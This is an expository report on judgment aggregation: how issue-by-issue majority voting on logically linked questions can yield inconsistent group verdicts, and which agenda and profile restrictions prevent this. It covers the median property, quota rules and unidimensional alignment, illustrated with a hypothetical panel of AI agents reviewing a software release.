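# Domain restrictions that make majority judgment consistent and non-manipulable

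## How majority voting on linked questions can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of group judgments. Courts, promotion committees, expert panels, company boards and teams of AI agents all face this problem. The usual method is majority voting, which in this report means a separate majority vote on each question. With a single question and an odd number of members, it always gives a clear answer. But when the questions are logically connected, the group's answers can contradict each other even though each member's answers are consistent. Legal scholars, economists and philosophers have worked out conditions under which this cannot happen, and under some of these conditions, no member can gain by voting dishonestly either.

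Consider three AI agents that review a piece of software before its release. They vote on three statements:

- a: the code has a flaw.
- b: an attacker can reach the flaw.
- c: the team should block the release.

Under the company's release policy, c holds exactly when a and b both hold. Statement b concerns the place where the agents suspect a flaw, so an agent can accept b and reject a if it believes that an attacker could reach that line of code but that nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the agents vote as follows, with each ballot named after its answers on a and b.

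| | a: flaw | b: reachable | c: block | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes | YY |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no | YN |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no | NY |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (1–2) | |

The team now holds that the code has a flaw, that an attacker can reach it, and that the release should go ahead. The policy forbids that combination, yet each agent applied the policy correctly.

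List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the contradiction arises because the majorities consist of different members. Agents 1 and 2 form the majority for a, agents 1 and 3 form the majority for b, and only agent 1 belongs to both. With more premises, there may be no one who accepts them all. In their workplace example, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

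### From courts to panels of AI agents

The modern literature on the problem began with courts. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant argues that his confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected, and either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction. Judge A accepts the complaint about the confession, Judge B the complaint about the jury, and Judge C neither. If the court votes on each ground separately, both fail by two votes to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges would overturn it.

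These are the same ballots as in the software review. Let a stand for "the confession was sound", b for "the jury was sound" and c for "the conviction stands". Then Judge C votes YY, Judge B votes YN and Judge A votes NY. Kornhauser and Sager found the result unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an advantage in voting ground by ground, since a court that agrees on its reasons can more easily treat similar cases alike.

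Later work usually illustrates the point with a contract case, in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) use that case in *The Many as One* and call the problem the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces problems with the same structure to earlier work by Poisson, in 1837, and then by the Italian legal theorist Vacca.

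Some groups have no reason to mind such a contradiction. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two think the quality of the food should decide, and two think the rib restaurant has better food, but two want to go to the bistro, one of them because it is close by. Voting on the reasons would lead the friends to the rib restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager see nothing wrong with going to the bistro, since the friends are only pooling preferences and don't have to justify them to anyone. A court does have to justify its decisions, and so does a review team whose developers want to know why it blocked their release or let through code it had called flawed.

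Panels of AI agents already vote in both ways. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that checks whether evidence supports a claim. A "skeptic" looks for contradictions and unsupported parts of the claim, an "advocate" defends it, and a "domain expert" checks whether the evidence covers every part. The panel votes only on the conclusion, because each agent gives one verdict on the whole claim. Fixed rules combine these verdicts, and a two-agent majority overrides the skeptic's veto.

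By contrast, the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three models from different companies (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judge each assertion separately and uses the majority verdict on each. This procedure, the same as in the table above, is harmless when the assertions are logically independent, but it can produce contradictory verdicts when some of them imply others. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) quotes List on the importance of such results for AI systems in which several agents combine information.

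### The terms, applied to the example

A proposition is a statement that each member accepts or rejects. The agenda is the set of propositions to be decided and their negations, which for the review team are a, not-a, b, not-b, c and not-c. A member's judgment set, or ballot, is the set of agenda propositions the member accepts. Agent 2's judgment set is {a, not-b, not-c}. It is complete because it settles every question, and consistent because all three propositions can be true together under the policy. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete ballots, but only four are consistent under the policy: YY, YN, NY and NN. Only YY contains c.

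A profile is the list of all members' judgment sets in one vote, here (YY, YN, NY). The domain of a voting rule is the set of profiles the rule must handle. With three members and four possible judgment sets each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. A domain restriction removes some of them.

Majority voting produces a contradiction in six of the 64 combinations of ballots, the six ways of assigning YY, YN and NY to the three agents. If each agent picked one of the four ballots at random, the chance of a contradiction would be 6/64, or about 9 percent. The chance rises towards 25 percent as the number of agents grows, because a and b each win a majority about half the time, independently of each other, while only about a quarter of the agents accept c. Real agents do not vote at random, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

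For a larger team the condition is easy to write down. Let y be the number of YY ballots, p the number of YN ballots and q the number of NY ballots among n members, with n odd. The team contradicts itself exactly when

y + p > n/2, y + q > n/2 and y < n/2.

For example, if two of five members vote YY, two vote YN and one votes NY, then a wins four to one and b wins three to two, but c loses two to three.

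One more term does much of the work in what follows. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true, although every smaller part of it can. Leaving aside the trivial pairs of a proposition and its own negation, the review team's agenda has three:

- {a, b, not-c}: a reachable flaw, but no block.
- {not-a, c}: a block without a flaw.
- {not-b, c}: a block without a reachable flaw.

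The set {a, b, not-c} is minimal because removing any one member leaves a pair that an agent can coherently believe. Removing not-c leaves the pair accepted on ballot YY, removing b leaves the pair on YN, and removing a leaves the pair on NY. These are the three ballots in the table. Each agent accepts two of the three propositions and leaves out a different one, so every proposition gets two votes.

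### Why the connection rule is not up for a vote

The agents apply the rule that c holds exactly when a and b both hold, but the rule is not on the agenda and they do not vote on it. This is the usual situation, since judges do not vote on legal doctrine afresh in each case and a review team gets its release policy from outside. *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) models such rules as constraints and defines the consistency of a set of judgments relative to them. Without the policy, {a, b, not-c} would be consistent.

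A group can also vote on the rule itself. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) presents the contract case with the rule as a fourth proposition, which all three judges accept. The majority judgments are still contradictory, now in ordinary logic, because majorities accept a, b and the rule but reject c.

The minimal inconsistent set behind the paradox grows from three propositions to four. The pair {not-a, c} is no longer inconsistent by itself, because a member who rejects the rule can hold both. Each member now has eight consistent ballots, one for each combination of answers on a, b and c, and those answers determine whether the rule holds in the case at hand.

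Letting agents vote on the rule also creates new contradictions. Suppose agent 1 finds no flaw, would not block the release and accepts the rule. Agent 2 finds no flaw but would block anyway, and agent 3 finds a reachable flaw but would not block, so both reject the rule. By majority, the team then finds no flaw, declines to block and rejects the rule, even though the rule requires the team not to block flawless code. Holding the rule fixed prevents such cases and leaves four ballots to consider.

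### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for a better way of counting. List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives fails too. Their theorem concerns any agenda that contains at least two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both hold") and the negations of these. In the software review, c plays the part of the conjunction. They place three conditions on the voting rule:

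- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile, provided that each member's judgment set is complete and consistent and contains whatever follows from it on the agenda.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

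No rule that meets all three conditions always gives the group a judgment set that is complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence. Majority voting, a two-thirds rule and a unanimity rule all meet the conditions, so each must sometimes produce a judgment set that is inconsistent or incomplete.

With the ballots YY, YN and NY, two agents support a, two support b and two support not-c. A rule that treats all agents alike and all propositions alike must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three breaks the policy. If the rule accepts none but must settle every question, the result is not-a, not-b and c, which also breaks the policy because it blocks flawless code.

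Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A group may well think that reasons and conclusions deserve different treatment. Premise-based voting takes majority votes on a and b and derives c from the results, so the review team blocks the release. Conclusion-based voting takes a majority vote on c alone, so the release goes ahead. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggested that judges choose between the two methods case by case in a "metavote", after discussing questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasons matter more.

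Relaxing the other conditions also has drawbacks. Giving up anonymity means giving some members more say than others, and *Judgment aggregation* (List 2012) reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees that, for the same agendas, only dictatorships satisfy the remaining conditions. Giving up completeness allows a higher threshold. If the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, any threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the review team k is three, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, which among three agents means all of them. On the ballots YY, YN and NY, the team would then accept no proposition, so it would reach no conclusion about whether the code has a flaw.

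### Two ways to keep majority voting

Majority voting satisfies anonymity and systematicity whatever the questions are. A group that wants to keep majority voting and reach coherent verdicts on every question it asks can therefore change either the questions or the range of ballots the rule must handle.

Changing the questions means restricting the agenda. If the review team votes only on a and b, the majority judgments cannot contradict each other, because the two statements are independent. The team can also vote on c alone, but then it has no recorded reasons. Some linked agendas are safe too. These are the ones with the median property, which concerns the size of the minimal inconsistent sets. Whoever frames the questions can check for this property before anyone votes, and an agenda that has it is safe however the members vote.

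Under a restriction on profiles, the team still votes on a, b and c, but the ballots YY, YN and NY never occur together. If agent 3 had voted YY, for instance, a would have passed unanimously, b and c would have passed by two votes to one, and the verdict would have been consistent. One such restriction is unidimensional alignment, which a profile meets when the members can be placed in a single order that puts the supporters of each proposition on one side and its opponents on the other.

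A condition on profiles, unlike a well-chosen agenda, depends on what the members believe, and List treats whether a given group meets it as an empirical question. Members of an expert panel may disagree less than a large and varied electorate does. Discussion before the vote may also bring members' views closer together. List and Pettit call this the convergence strategy, but they leave open whether deliberation has that effect.

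## Sets of questions on which majority verdicts are always consistent

A group that cannot predict how its members will vote can still choose an agenda with the median property. An agenda has this property if no minimal inconsistent set on it has more than two members, so whenever several propositions on it cannot all be true, at least two of them cannot both be true. The review team's agenda lacks the property because {a, b, not-c} is a minimal inconsistent set with three members.

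Nehring and Puppe (2010) show in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* that majority voting gives a complete and consistent verdict, whatever ballots the members cast, exactly when the agenda has the median property and the number of members is odd. If the agenda has the median property but the number of members is even, ties can leave questions open, but the propositions that win a majority are still consistent with one another.

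### Why pairs are safe and larger sets are not

If an agenda has the median property and every ballot is consistent, majority verdicts are also consistent. If the verdicts were inconsistent, then by the median property two of the accepted propositions, p and q, could not both be true. More than half of the members would have accepted p and more than half would have accepted q, so at least one member would have accepted both, and that member's ballot would be inconsistent. In a team of five, for example, three votes for p and three for q make six votes, so at least one member must have voted for both.

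The argument uses only the fact that nobody accepts both p and q. It therefore also applies to an agenda without the median property if every minimal inconsistent set contains two propositions that nobody accepts together. This condition is called value restriction.

Endriss (2016), in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, shows that majority voting can produce a contradiction on any agenda that lacks the median property, because three majorities need not have a member in common. Such an agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members, including some propositions x, y and z. Suppose agent 1 accepts everything in the set except x, agent 2 everything except y, and agent 3 everything except z. Each ballot is consistent, because removing any proposition from a minimal inconsistent set makes it consistent. The propositions x, y and z each get two votes out of three, and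 any others in the set get all three, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

For {a, b, not-c}, this recipe gives the ballots YY, YN and NY. A larger team produces the same contradiction if it splits into three groups of nearly equal size and each group votes like a different one of the three agents. The recipe works for every team size except two and four, where ties prevent the contradiction.

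### Agendas that pass and agendas that fail

Majority verdicts are always consistent when the questions are unlinked, because the only minimal inconsistent sets are pairs of a proposition and its negation. They are also consistent when there are only two questions, however they are linked, since a minimal inconsistent set of three propositions needs three different questions. Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, give the example of a jury that votes on whether a suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer. The jurors agree that nobody may accept both "no knife" and "murderer". Because this combination is a pair, majority voting cannot produce it unless some juror accepts both.

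Majority verdicts are also always consistent on graded questions. Suppose the review team grades a flaw from 0 to 3 by voting on three statements: severity is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3. An agent who accepts one of these must accept all the lower ones, so the only way to be inconsistent is to accept a higher threshold and reject a lower one. If five agents would give the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the first statement gets four votes, the second three and the third two, so the team's verdict is grade 2, the median. With an odd number of agents, the majority verdict is always the median grade. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, describe the same structure in academic hiring, where a committee judges whether a candidate deserves at least one point, at least two, and so on.

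A fixed budget can make majority verdicts inconsistent. *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) considers groups that divide money by voting on whether each claimant should get at least one dollar, at least two, and so on. Each claimant's majority amount is again the median, but the medians need not add up to the budget. For instance, suppose three agents have two engineer-days to spend on three flaws. Each agent wants to give one day to each of two flaws, and each leaves out a different flaw. Every flaw then wins a day by two votes to one, for a total of three days, one more than the budget.

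Small changes in the members' assumptions can matter just as much. For example, three agents may be trying to find which of three components caused a crash. If they assume only that at most one component is to blame, every minimal inconsistent set is a pair, such as blaming two components at once, and the agenda meets the condition. If they assume that exactly one is to blame, clearing all three becomes a minimal inconsistent set of size three. If each agent then blames a different component, the majority clears every component by two votes to one, although all three agents are sure that one component is to blame.

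Conditional statements can also make majority verdicts inconsistent. *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications* (Dietrich 2010) gives the example of a central bank board that votes on whether growth will pick up (a), whether inflation will pick up (b), and whether inflation will pick up if growth does (a implies b). A third of the board accepts all three. Another third expects neither growth nor inflation to pick up but accepts the conditional, and the last third expects only growth to pick up and rejects the conditional. The majority verdicts therefore form the inconsistent set {a, a implies b, not-b}.

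### Rewording the questions as a chain

The review team can give its agenda the median property by replacing the question b with "a and b", meaning that the code has a flaw and an attacker can reach it. With the same opinions as before, the three agents now vote as follows.

| | a: flaw | a and b: reachable flaw | c: block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
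| Agent 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | no (1–2) | no (1–2) |

Every remaining conflict is between two propositions. Nobody can consistently accept that there is a reachable flaw and deny that there is a flaw, and c is now equivalent to "a and b". The questions form a chain, like the severity grades, in which a yes to one question requires a yes to every earlier one.

The team gives up a verdict on b alone. Agent 3 believes that an attacker could reach the suspect line, but the ballot has no question about this, so agent 3 votes exactly like an agent who rejects both premises. By accepting a and rejecting "a and b", the team also implies that b is false, even though two of its three agents accept b.

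Whoever words the questions also decides which premise the team ends up rejecting. If the team had kept b and replaced a, then with the same opinions it would have accepted b and rejected "a and b", which implies that the code has no flaw. The release goes ahead either way, because "a and b" is equivalent to c and gets the same votes. The chain therefore gives the same decision as conclusion-based voting and adds a verdict on one of the reasons. But developers who read the record would conclude either that the flaw is out of reach or that there is no flaw, depending on the wording.

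Longer conjunctions work the same way. List and Pettit's three employees each doubt a different reason for giving up a pay rise. They could vote on whether the danger is serious, then on whether the danger is serious and the measure effective, and then on whether the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss bearable. Two of them accept the first statement, one accepts the second and nobody accepts the third. The group therefore accepts only the first statement, as does the employee who thinks the danger is serious but the measure ineffective.

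Rankings are a more surprising case of rewording. If three members rank three options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it arises because these three comparisons form a minimal inconsistent set. Nehring and Puppe point out that for rankings with ties, a different set of questions has the median property. For each group of options, members say whether it is a bottom tier, meaning that everything outside the group ranks above everything in it. Of any two bottom tiers in a ranking, one must contain the other, so every minimal inconsistent set consists of two judgments.

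On these questions the three cyclic rankings produce no contradiction. Each single option and each pair of options is a bottom tier for at most one member, so the majority rejects them all and accepts only the set of all three options. The verdict is therefore a three-way tie, which is consistent but doesn't help a group that needs to choose one option. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether such a reframing solves the problem.

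### Checking an agenda three ballots at a time

The median of three admissible ballots is the ballot that gives, on each question, the answer found on at least two of them. For instance, if three agents grade a flaw 0, 1 and 3 on the severity questions, the median ballot gives it grade 1. A set of admissible ballots is a median space if the median of any three of its ballots is also admissible.

This is the median property in another form, because the median ballot is the majority verdict of a three-member team. An agenda on which three members always reach consistent majority verdicts therefore guarantees consistency for any odd number of members. Majority voting on such agendas is also strategy-proof, given certain assumptions about what members want.

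The review team's original agenda has four admissible ballots, so there are four ways to choose three different ones. Three of these give an admissible majority verdict. For example, the median of YY, YN and NN is YN. The fourth, YY, YN and NY, gives yes to a, yes to b and no to c, which is not admissible, so majority verdicts on this agenda are not always consistent.

Logicians characterize the same class of agendas by the complexity of the rules for a valid ballot. A set of ballots is a median space exactly when it can be described by constraints that each involve at most two questions, such as "nobody accepts severity 3 and rejects severity 2". *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to the computer scientist Thomas Schaefer. The result gives people who draft questions a quick warning sign. A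 rule of the form "if this holds, that holds" is safe, but a rule with two conditions, such as "if the flaw exists and an attacker can reach it, block", is unsafe unless simpler rules already imply it.

Szegedy and Xu use a related definition that gives a convenient test. If every pair of answers in a combination occurs on some admissible ballot, the whole combination should be admissible too. The combination "yes to a, yes to b, no to c" fails this test. Ballot YY contains the first two answers, YN contains yes to a with no to c, and NY contains yes to b with no to c, but no admissible ballot contains all three.

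The difficulty of checking whether an agenda has the median property depends on how the agenda is represented. When the propositions are logical formulas, Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete, as Endriss reports. Computer scientists believe Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The check is hard because an agenda can lack the median property due to any one of a huge number of subsets, and even confirming that a given subset is inconsistent can be hard.

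The task is much easier when the admissible ballots are listed. Díaz and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds a description by two-question constraints, if one exists, in time polynomial in the length of the list. The list can be long, since 20 unlinked questions allow over a million ballots. But ten yes-or-no questions allow at most 1,024 ballots, or about 178 million combinations of three, which an ordinary computer can check.

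A designer may also not know which voting rule a group will use. Endriss describes a stricter property that makes an agenda safe for every rule in a broad class. It requires the two propositions in every clashing pair to be logical opposites. Unlinked questions meet this requirement, but the review team's reworded agenda does not. Suppose the team accepts a proposition when an odd number of members vote for it. With the ballots in the table above, it would reject a, which has two votes, and accept "a and b", which has one. No sensible group would use this rule, so for majority voting the weaker median property is the one to check.

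### Raising the threshold, and other rules

Some groups cannot change their questions because a court's doctrine or a company's policy dictates them. Nehring and Puppe's Intersection Property is a general test for which voting rules such a group could use instead of majority voting. It covers rules that decide each proposition based only on who supports it, and under which extra support never hurts. Call a set of members a winning coalition for a proposition if their support is enough to get it accepted. The rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set of propositions, any choice of one winning coalition per proposition has at least one member who belongs to all the chosen coalitions. If the group accepted the whole inconsistent set, that member would have accepted it too, which no consistent member does.

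Majority voting among three agents passes this test for pairs, since any two majorities share at least one agent. It fails for sets of three, because agents 1 and 2, agents 1 and 3, and agents 2 and 3 each form a majority, and no agent belongs to all three majorities.

If the rule accepts every proposition that gets at least m votes out of n, the test reduces to counting rejections. A proposition can pass even though n − m members reject it. For a group to accept all z propositions in a minimal inconsistent set, every member must reject at least one of them, so there must be at least n rejections to go round. The z propositions can absorb at most z(n − m) rejections. A contradiction is therefore impossible when z(n − m) is less than n. This is the threshold of more than (k − 1)/k described earlier, now counted in votes and with z in place of k:

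m > n − n/z.

Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. For a five-member team with z = 3, the right-hand side is 5 − 5/3, or about 3.3, so a proposition needs four votes to pass. With a quota of three, the three propositions could all pass despite six rejections in total, more than enough for each of the five members to reject one. With a quota of four, they could all pass only if there were at most three rejections, too few for every member to reject one.

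| Members | Votes needed, z = 2 | Votes needed, z = 3 | Votes needed, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The column for z = 2 is simple majority voting. Teams of four are an exception because a majority of four is three votes, which is also the quota for z = 3, as the row for four members shows. A four-member review team therefore never contradicts itself by majority on a, b and c, but it can tie. If two agents vote YY, one votes YN and one votes NY, then a and b pass by three votes to one and the vote on c is two to two. The team has found a reachable flaw but has not decided whether to block the release. If a fifth agent votes YN, c fails by three votes to two while a and b still pass, so the contradiction returns.

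Higher quotas leave the same kind of gap in larger teams. With five members and a quota of four, the ballots YY, YY, YY, YN and NY give a and b four votes each but c only three, so the team accepts a and b but not c, which follows from them. Dietrich and List show that a uniform quota below unanimity avoids such gaps on every profile exactly when the agenda has the median property.

A group that wants an answer to every question could instead vote on them one at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. With the original ballots, the review team would block the release if it voted on a and b first, and would let it through if it started with c. Nehring and colleagues show that the order never affects the outcome if and only if the agenda has the median property. They also prove that if no minimal inconsistent set has more than three members, some orders may overrule a majority but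 none can overrule a unanimous group. If a minimal inconsistent set has four or more members, some orders can overrule even a unanimous group. If the employees voted on their three reasons first, they would have to give up the pay rise that all three of them want to keep.

### When some rule works but majority voting does not

Even if majority voting fails on an agenda, other rules that count votes on each question separately may always give a complete answer, though they may not be attractive. For the review team's agenda, Nehring and Puppe find that only one such rule treats all members alike and never lets extra support for an answer hurt it. That rule answers no to every question unless the members unanimously say yes, so a single agent who sees no flaw would be enough to let the release through.

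For {a, b, a implies b}, the result depends on what "implies" means. In classical logic, "a implies b" is false only when a is true and b is false. Dietrich and List show that on this reading only one quota rule is always complete and consistent, and they call it questionable. It accepts a only if every member does, but accepts b if at least one member does, and the same goes for "a implies b". If the third proposition is instead "a if and only if b", no quota rule is always complete and consistent, and Nehring and Puppe show that the rules that remain are dictatorships.

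Dietrich argues that these results rest on a poor translation of ordinary speech. A central banker who denies that growth would bring inflation is talking about what would happen if growth picked up, not claiming that growth will happen and inflation won't. On this subjunctive reading, the banker can deny the link while holding any view about growth and inflation themselves, and many more quota rules become consistent. For a single implication from a to b, the condition is that the quota for b is no higher than the quota for a plus the quota for the link, minus the number of voters.

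A five-member board could, for instance, require four votes for a, four for the link and three for b, since 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. If four members accept a and four accept the link, at least three accept both, and those three must accept b. The same quotas fail under the classical reading, where anyone who accepts b must also accept the link. If three members accept b and the link, and the other two reject the link, the board accepts b and rejects the link, which classical logic forbids.

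Simple majority voting can still produce inconsistent verdicts on the subjunctive reading, because the set {a, a implies b, not-b} has three members and is inconsistent on either reading. If five people vote and every proposition needs three votes, the majorities for a and for the implication may share only one member (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), so b can still lose.

Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, changes the logic itself. Members must still be consistent by classical standards, but the group's verdicts are assessed in a weaker logic, in which majority results are consistent. As a result, the group may no longer draw some conclusions that any of its members could draw from the same propositions.

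The rules that Dietrich allows are consistent because they treat yes and no differently. The board in the example needs four votes to predict growth but only two to deny it. Nehring and Puppe prove a related result for agendas without the median property. If a rule of the kind they study always gives a complete and consistent answer and treats yes and no alike on every question, then a single member decides the outcome on at least one question.

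## Unidimensional alignment: members who can be placed in one order

A group that cannot reword its questions can still reach consistent majority verdicts if its members' ballots satisfy unidimensional alignment, a condition List published in 2003. A profile, meaning all the members' ballots taken together, is unidimensionally aligned if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. The order may differ from one profile to the next, but within a profile the same order has to work for every proposition. A unanimous vote on a proposition fits any order, because nobody is on the other side.

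In List's example, five members vote on two premises, a conclusion and the rule connecting them. Here are the ballots, using the letters from the software review.

| | Member 3 | Member 2 | Member 5 | Member 4 | Member 1 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | no | yes | yes | no (2–3) |
| b | yes | yes | no | no | no | no (2–3) |
| c | yes | no | no | no | no | no (1–4) |
| c exactly when a and b | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (4–1) |

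Along each line the answer changes only once. Member 3 accepts c but not a, which is coherent only because the rule is on the agenda and member 3 rejects it. If the members were listed in numerical order, the answers on b would be no, yes, yes, no, no, and the pattern would not appear, but the condition requires only that some such order exists. The majority verdict matches the ballot of member 5, who is in the middle of the order.

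### Why the middle member's ballot wins

In every aligned profile with an odd number n of members, the majority agrees with the middle member on every proposition. The middle member has (n − 1)/2 people on each side. If the middle member accepts a proposition, everyone on at least one side accepts it too, because alignment rules out having people who reject it on both sides of someone who accepts it. That makes at least (n − 1)/2 + 1 votes, which is a majority. If the middle member rejects the proposition, the same count gives a majority against it. The majority's verdict is complete and consistent because the middle member's ballot is. The severity grades discussed earlier are a special case, since agents who vote on them can always be ordered by the grade they would give.

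With an even number of members, there is a middle pair with (n − 2)/2 people on each side. If both members of the pair accept a proposition, so does everyone on at least one side, and the proposition gets at least n/2 + 1 votes. By the same argument, if both reject it, at least n/2 + 1 members reject it. If they disagree, everyone else votes with the nearer member of the pair, and the vote is a tie. The majority therefore accepts exactly the propositions that both middle members accept.

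Suppose four review agents vote YY, YY, YN and NN. The middle two ballots are YY and YN, so the team accepts a and ties on b and c. It has found a flaw but has not decided whether an attacker can reach it or whether to block the release. List calls such a verdict almost complete, since only exact ties are left undecided. The verdict also contains everything on the agenda that follows from it, because the same is true of each middle ballot. By contrast, the earlier team with ballots YY, YY, YN and NY, which accepted a and b but tied on c, was not aligned.

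The team can break its ties by siding with the same middle agent on every tied question, which gives YY or YN. Tossing a separate coin for each question could give yes to b and no to c, which is inconsistent with the team's acceptance of a. A tie-break that accepts b also rejects not-b, although each has two votes. A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike cannot do this, so with tie-breaking, systematicity holds only for questions that are not tied.

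### Whether another rule could do as well

List and Pettit's theorem ruled out every anonymous and systematic voting rule that has to handle all profiles. Majority voting works on aligned profiles, and List also argues that it is the only anonymous and systematic rule whose verdicts on those profiles are always almost complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

The proof starts from the fact that under such a rule only the number of votes for a proposition can matter. If k votes are enough to pass a proposition, then n − k votes are not, because otherwise a proposition and its negation could both pass. One of the two numbers must be enough, unless the vote is a tie. The next step shows that if k votes are enough, any larger number l is too. Suppose k members vote YY, some others vote NY, and the rest vote NN, so that a and c get k votes each and b gets l. If k votes are enough,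 the group accepts a and c. Since b follows from c, the group must also accept b, which has l votes. If some number above half were not enough, the smaller number on the other side would be, and then the larger number would have to be enough too, which is a contradiction. So any number above half is enough.

The middle of the row is special because any row that works also works in reverse, and reversing it leaves the middle member in place. A group could get a consistent result by adopting the ballot of the second member from the left, but which member that is depends on the direction chosen. In the five-member table, that member accepts b and rejects a, although each has two votes.

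Ron Holzman pointed out an error in the published uniqueness result, and List (2006) corrected it in *Corrigendum to "A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions"*. The original theorem assumed that the agenda contains at least two separate propositions and their conjunction. List replaced this with a different assumption, which is needed only to show that no other rule qualifies. The result about the middle member is unaffected.

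The original assumption is too weak. Suppose the three review agents also vote on a fourth proposition, that a and b are either both true or both false. Then no three different ballots can stand in one row, because whichever is in the middle, some proposition separates it from the other two. (With YY, YN and NN in that order, YY and NN accept the new proposition and YN rejects it.) An aligned profile now contains at most two different ballots. Consider a rule that accepts a proposition if it gets three votes or exactly one. When two agents agree and the third differs, this rule always returns the third agent's ballot. Its verdicts are complete and consistent, and it treats all members and all propositions alike. It meets every condition in the theorem, though nobody would want to use it. This cannot happen on the review team's actual agenda, because YY, NY and NN can stand in a row there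 and the proof goes through.

A later theorem, in Dietrich and List's *Majority voting on restricted domains* (2010), assumes almost nothing about the agenda and allows members to leave questions open. With an odd number of members, majority voting is the only anonymous and consistent rule that is neutral between acceptance and rejection, provided that the domain includes profiles in which each member accepts only a proposition p, only its negation, or nothing. Neutrality here means that if the members who accept a proposition in one profile are exactly those who do not accept it in another, the group accepts it in exactly one of the two profiles.

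Suppose k votes were enough for p, with k no more than half of n. By neutrality, either k or n − k votes are enough for not-p. Either way, there are enough members to cast both sets of votes, so the group would accept both p and not-p. The argument depends on members abstaining, so it does not cover a team whose agents must answer every question.

### Which ballots the review team can line up

For the review team, alignment fails exactly when YY, YN and NY are all present. Among these three ballots, YY is the only one that accepts c, YN is the only one that rejects b, and NY is the only one that rejects a. None of them can therefore stand between the other two, yet in any row one of them has to. If one of the three ballots is missing, a suitable row exists:

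- Without NY, the order is YY, YN, NN.
- Without YN, it is YY, NY, NN.
- Without YY, it is YN, NN, NY, and everybody rejects c.

Among the 64 possible profiles of a three-member team, alignment excludes only the six that lead to a contradiction. In larger teams it excludes far more than it needs to. A five-member team has 1,024 profiles, and alignment excludes the 390 that contain all three of the ballots YY, YN and NY, but only 150 of those produce a contradiction. For example, it excludes the profiles in which three members vote YY, one votes YN and one votes NY, although the result is consistent: a and b pass by four votes to one, and c passes by three to two. With nine members, only about 22 percent of profiles are aligned. List acknowledges that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and defends it as simple and easy to interpret.

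Alignment can fail even when no contradiction is possible. Suppose four agents vote only on a and b, which are logically independent, so any pair of answers is consistent. The agents vote YY, YN, NY and NN, with the answer on a first. Alignment on a requires YY and YN to fill one half of the row, and alignment on b requires YY and NY to fill one half. No order satisfies both requirements.

List therefore proposes a weaker condition, which splits the agenda into parts that share no basic propositions and requires alignment only within each part. In the example, a and b become separate parts, and a single yes-or-no question is always aligned, since those who say yes can be placed on the left. The majority verdict may then be a combination that no member holds. If three agents vote on three unlinked flaws, and each denies a different one and accepts the other two, the majority accepts all three.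 This is harmless because the answers cannot conflict.

This doesn't help with a, b and c, because c depends on both premises and so connects all three. It is most useful for a team with a long list of separate issues, each with its own premises and conclusion.

### Related conditions on preferences and judgments

Alignment resembles a much older idea about preferences. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting does not produce cycles if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged from left to right so that each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Alignment differs in that it orders the voters rather than the options.

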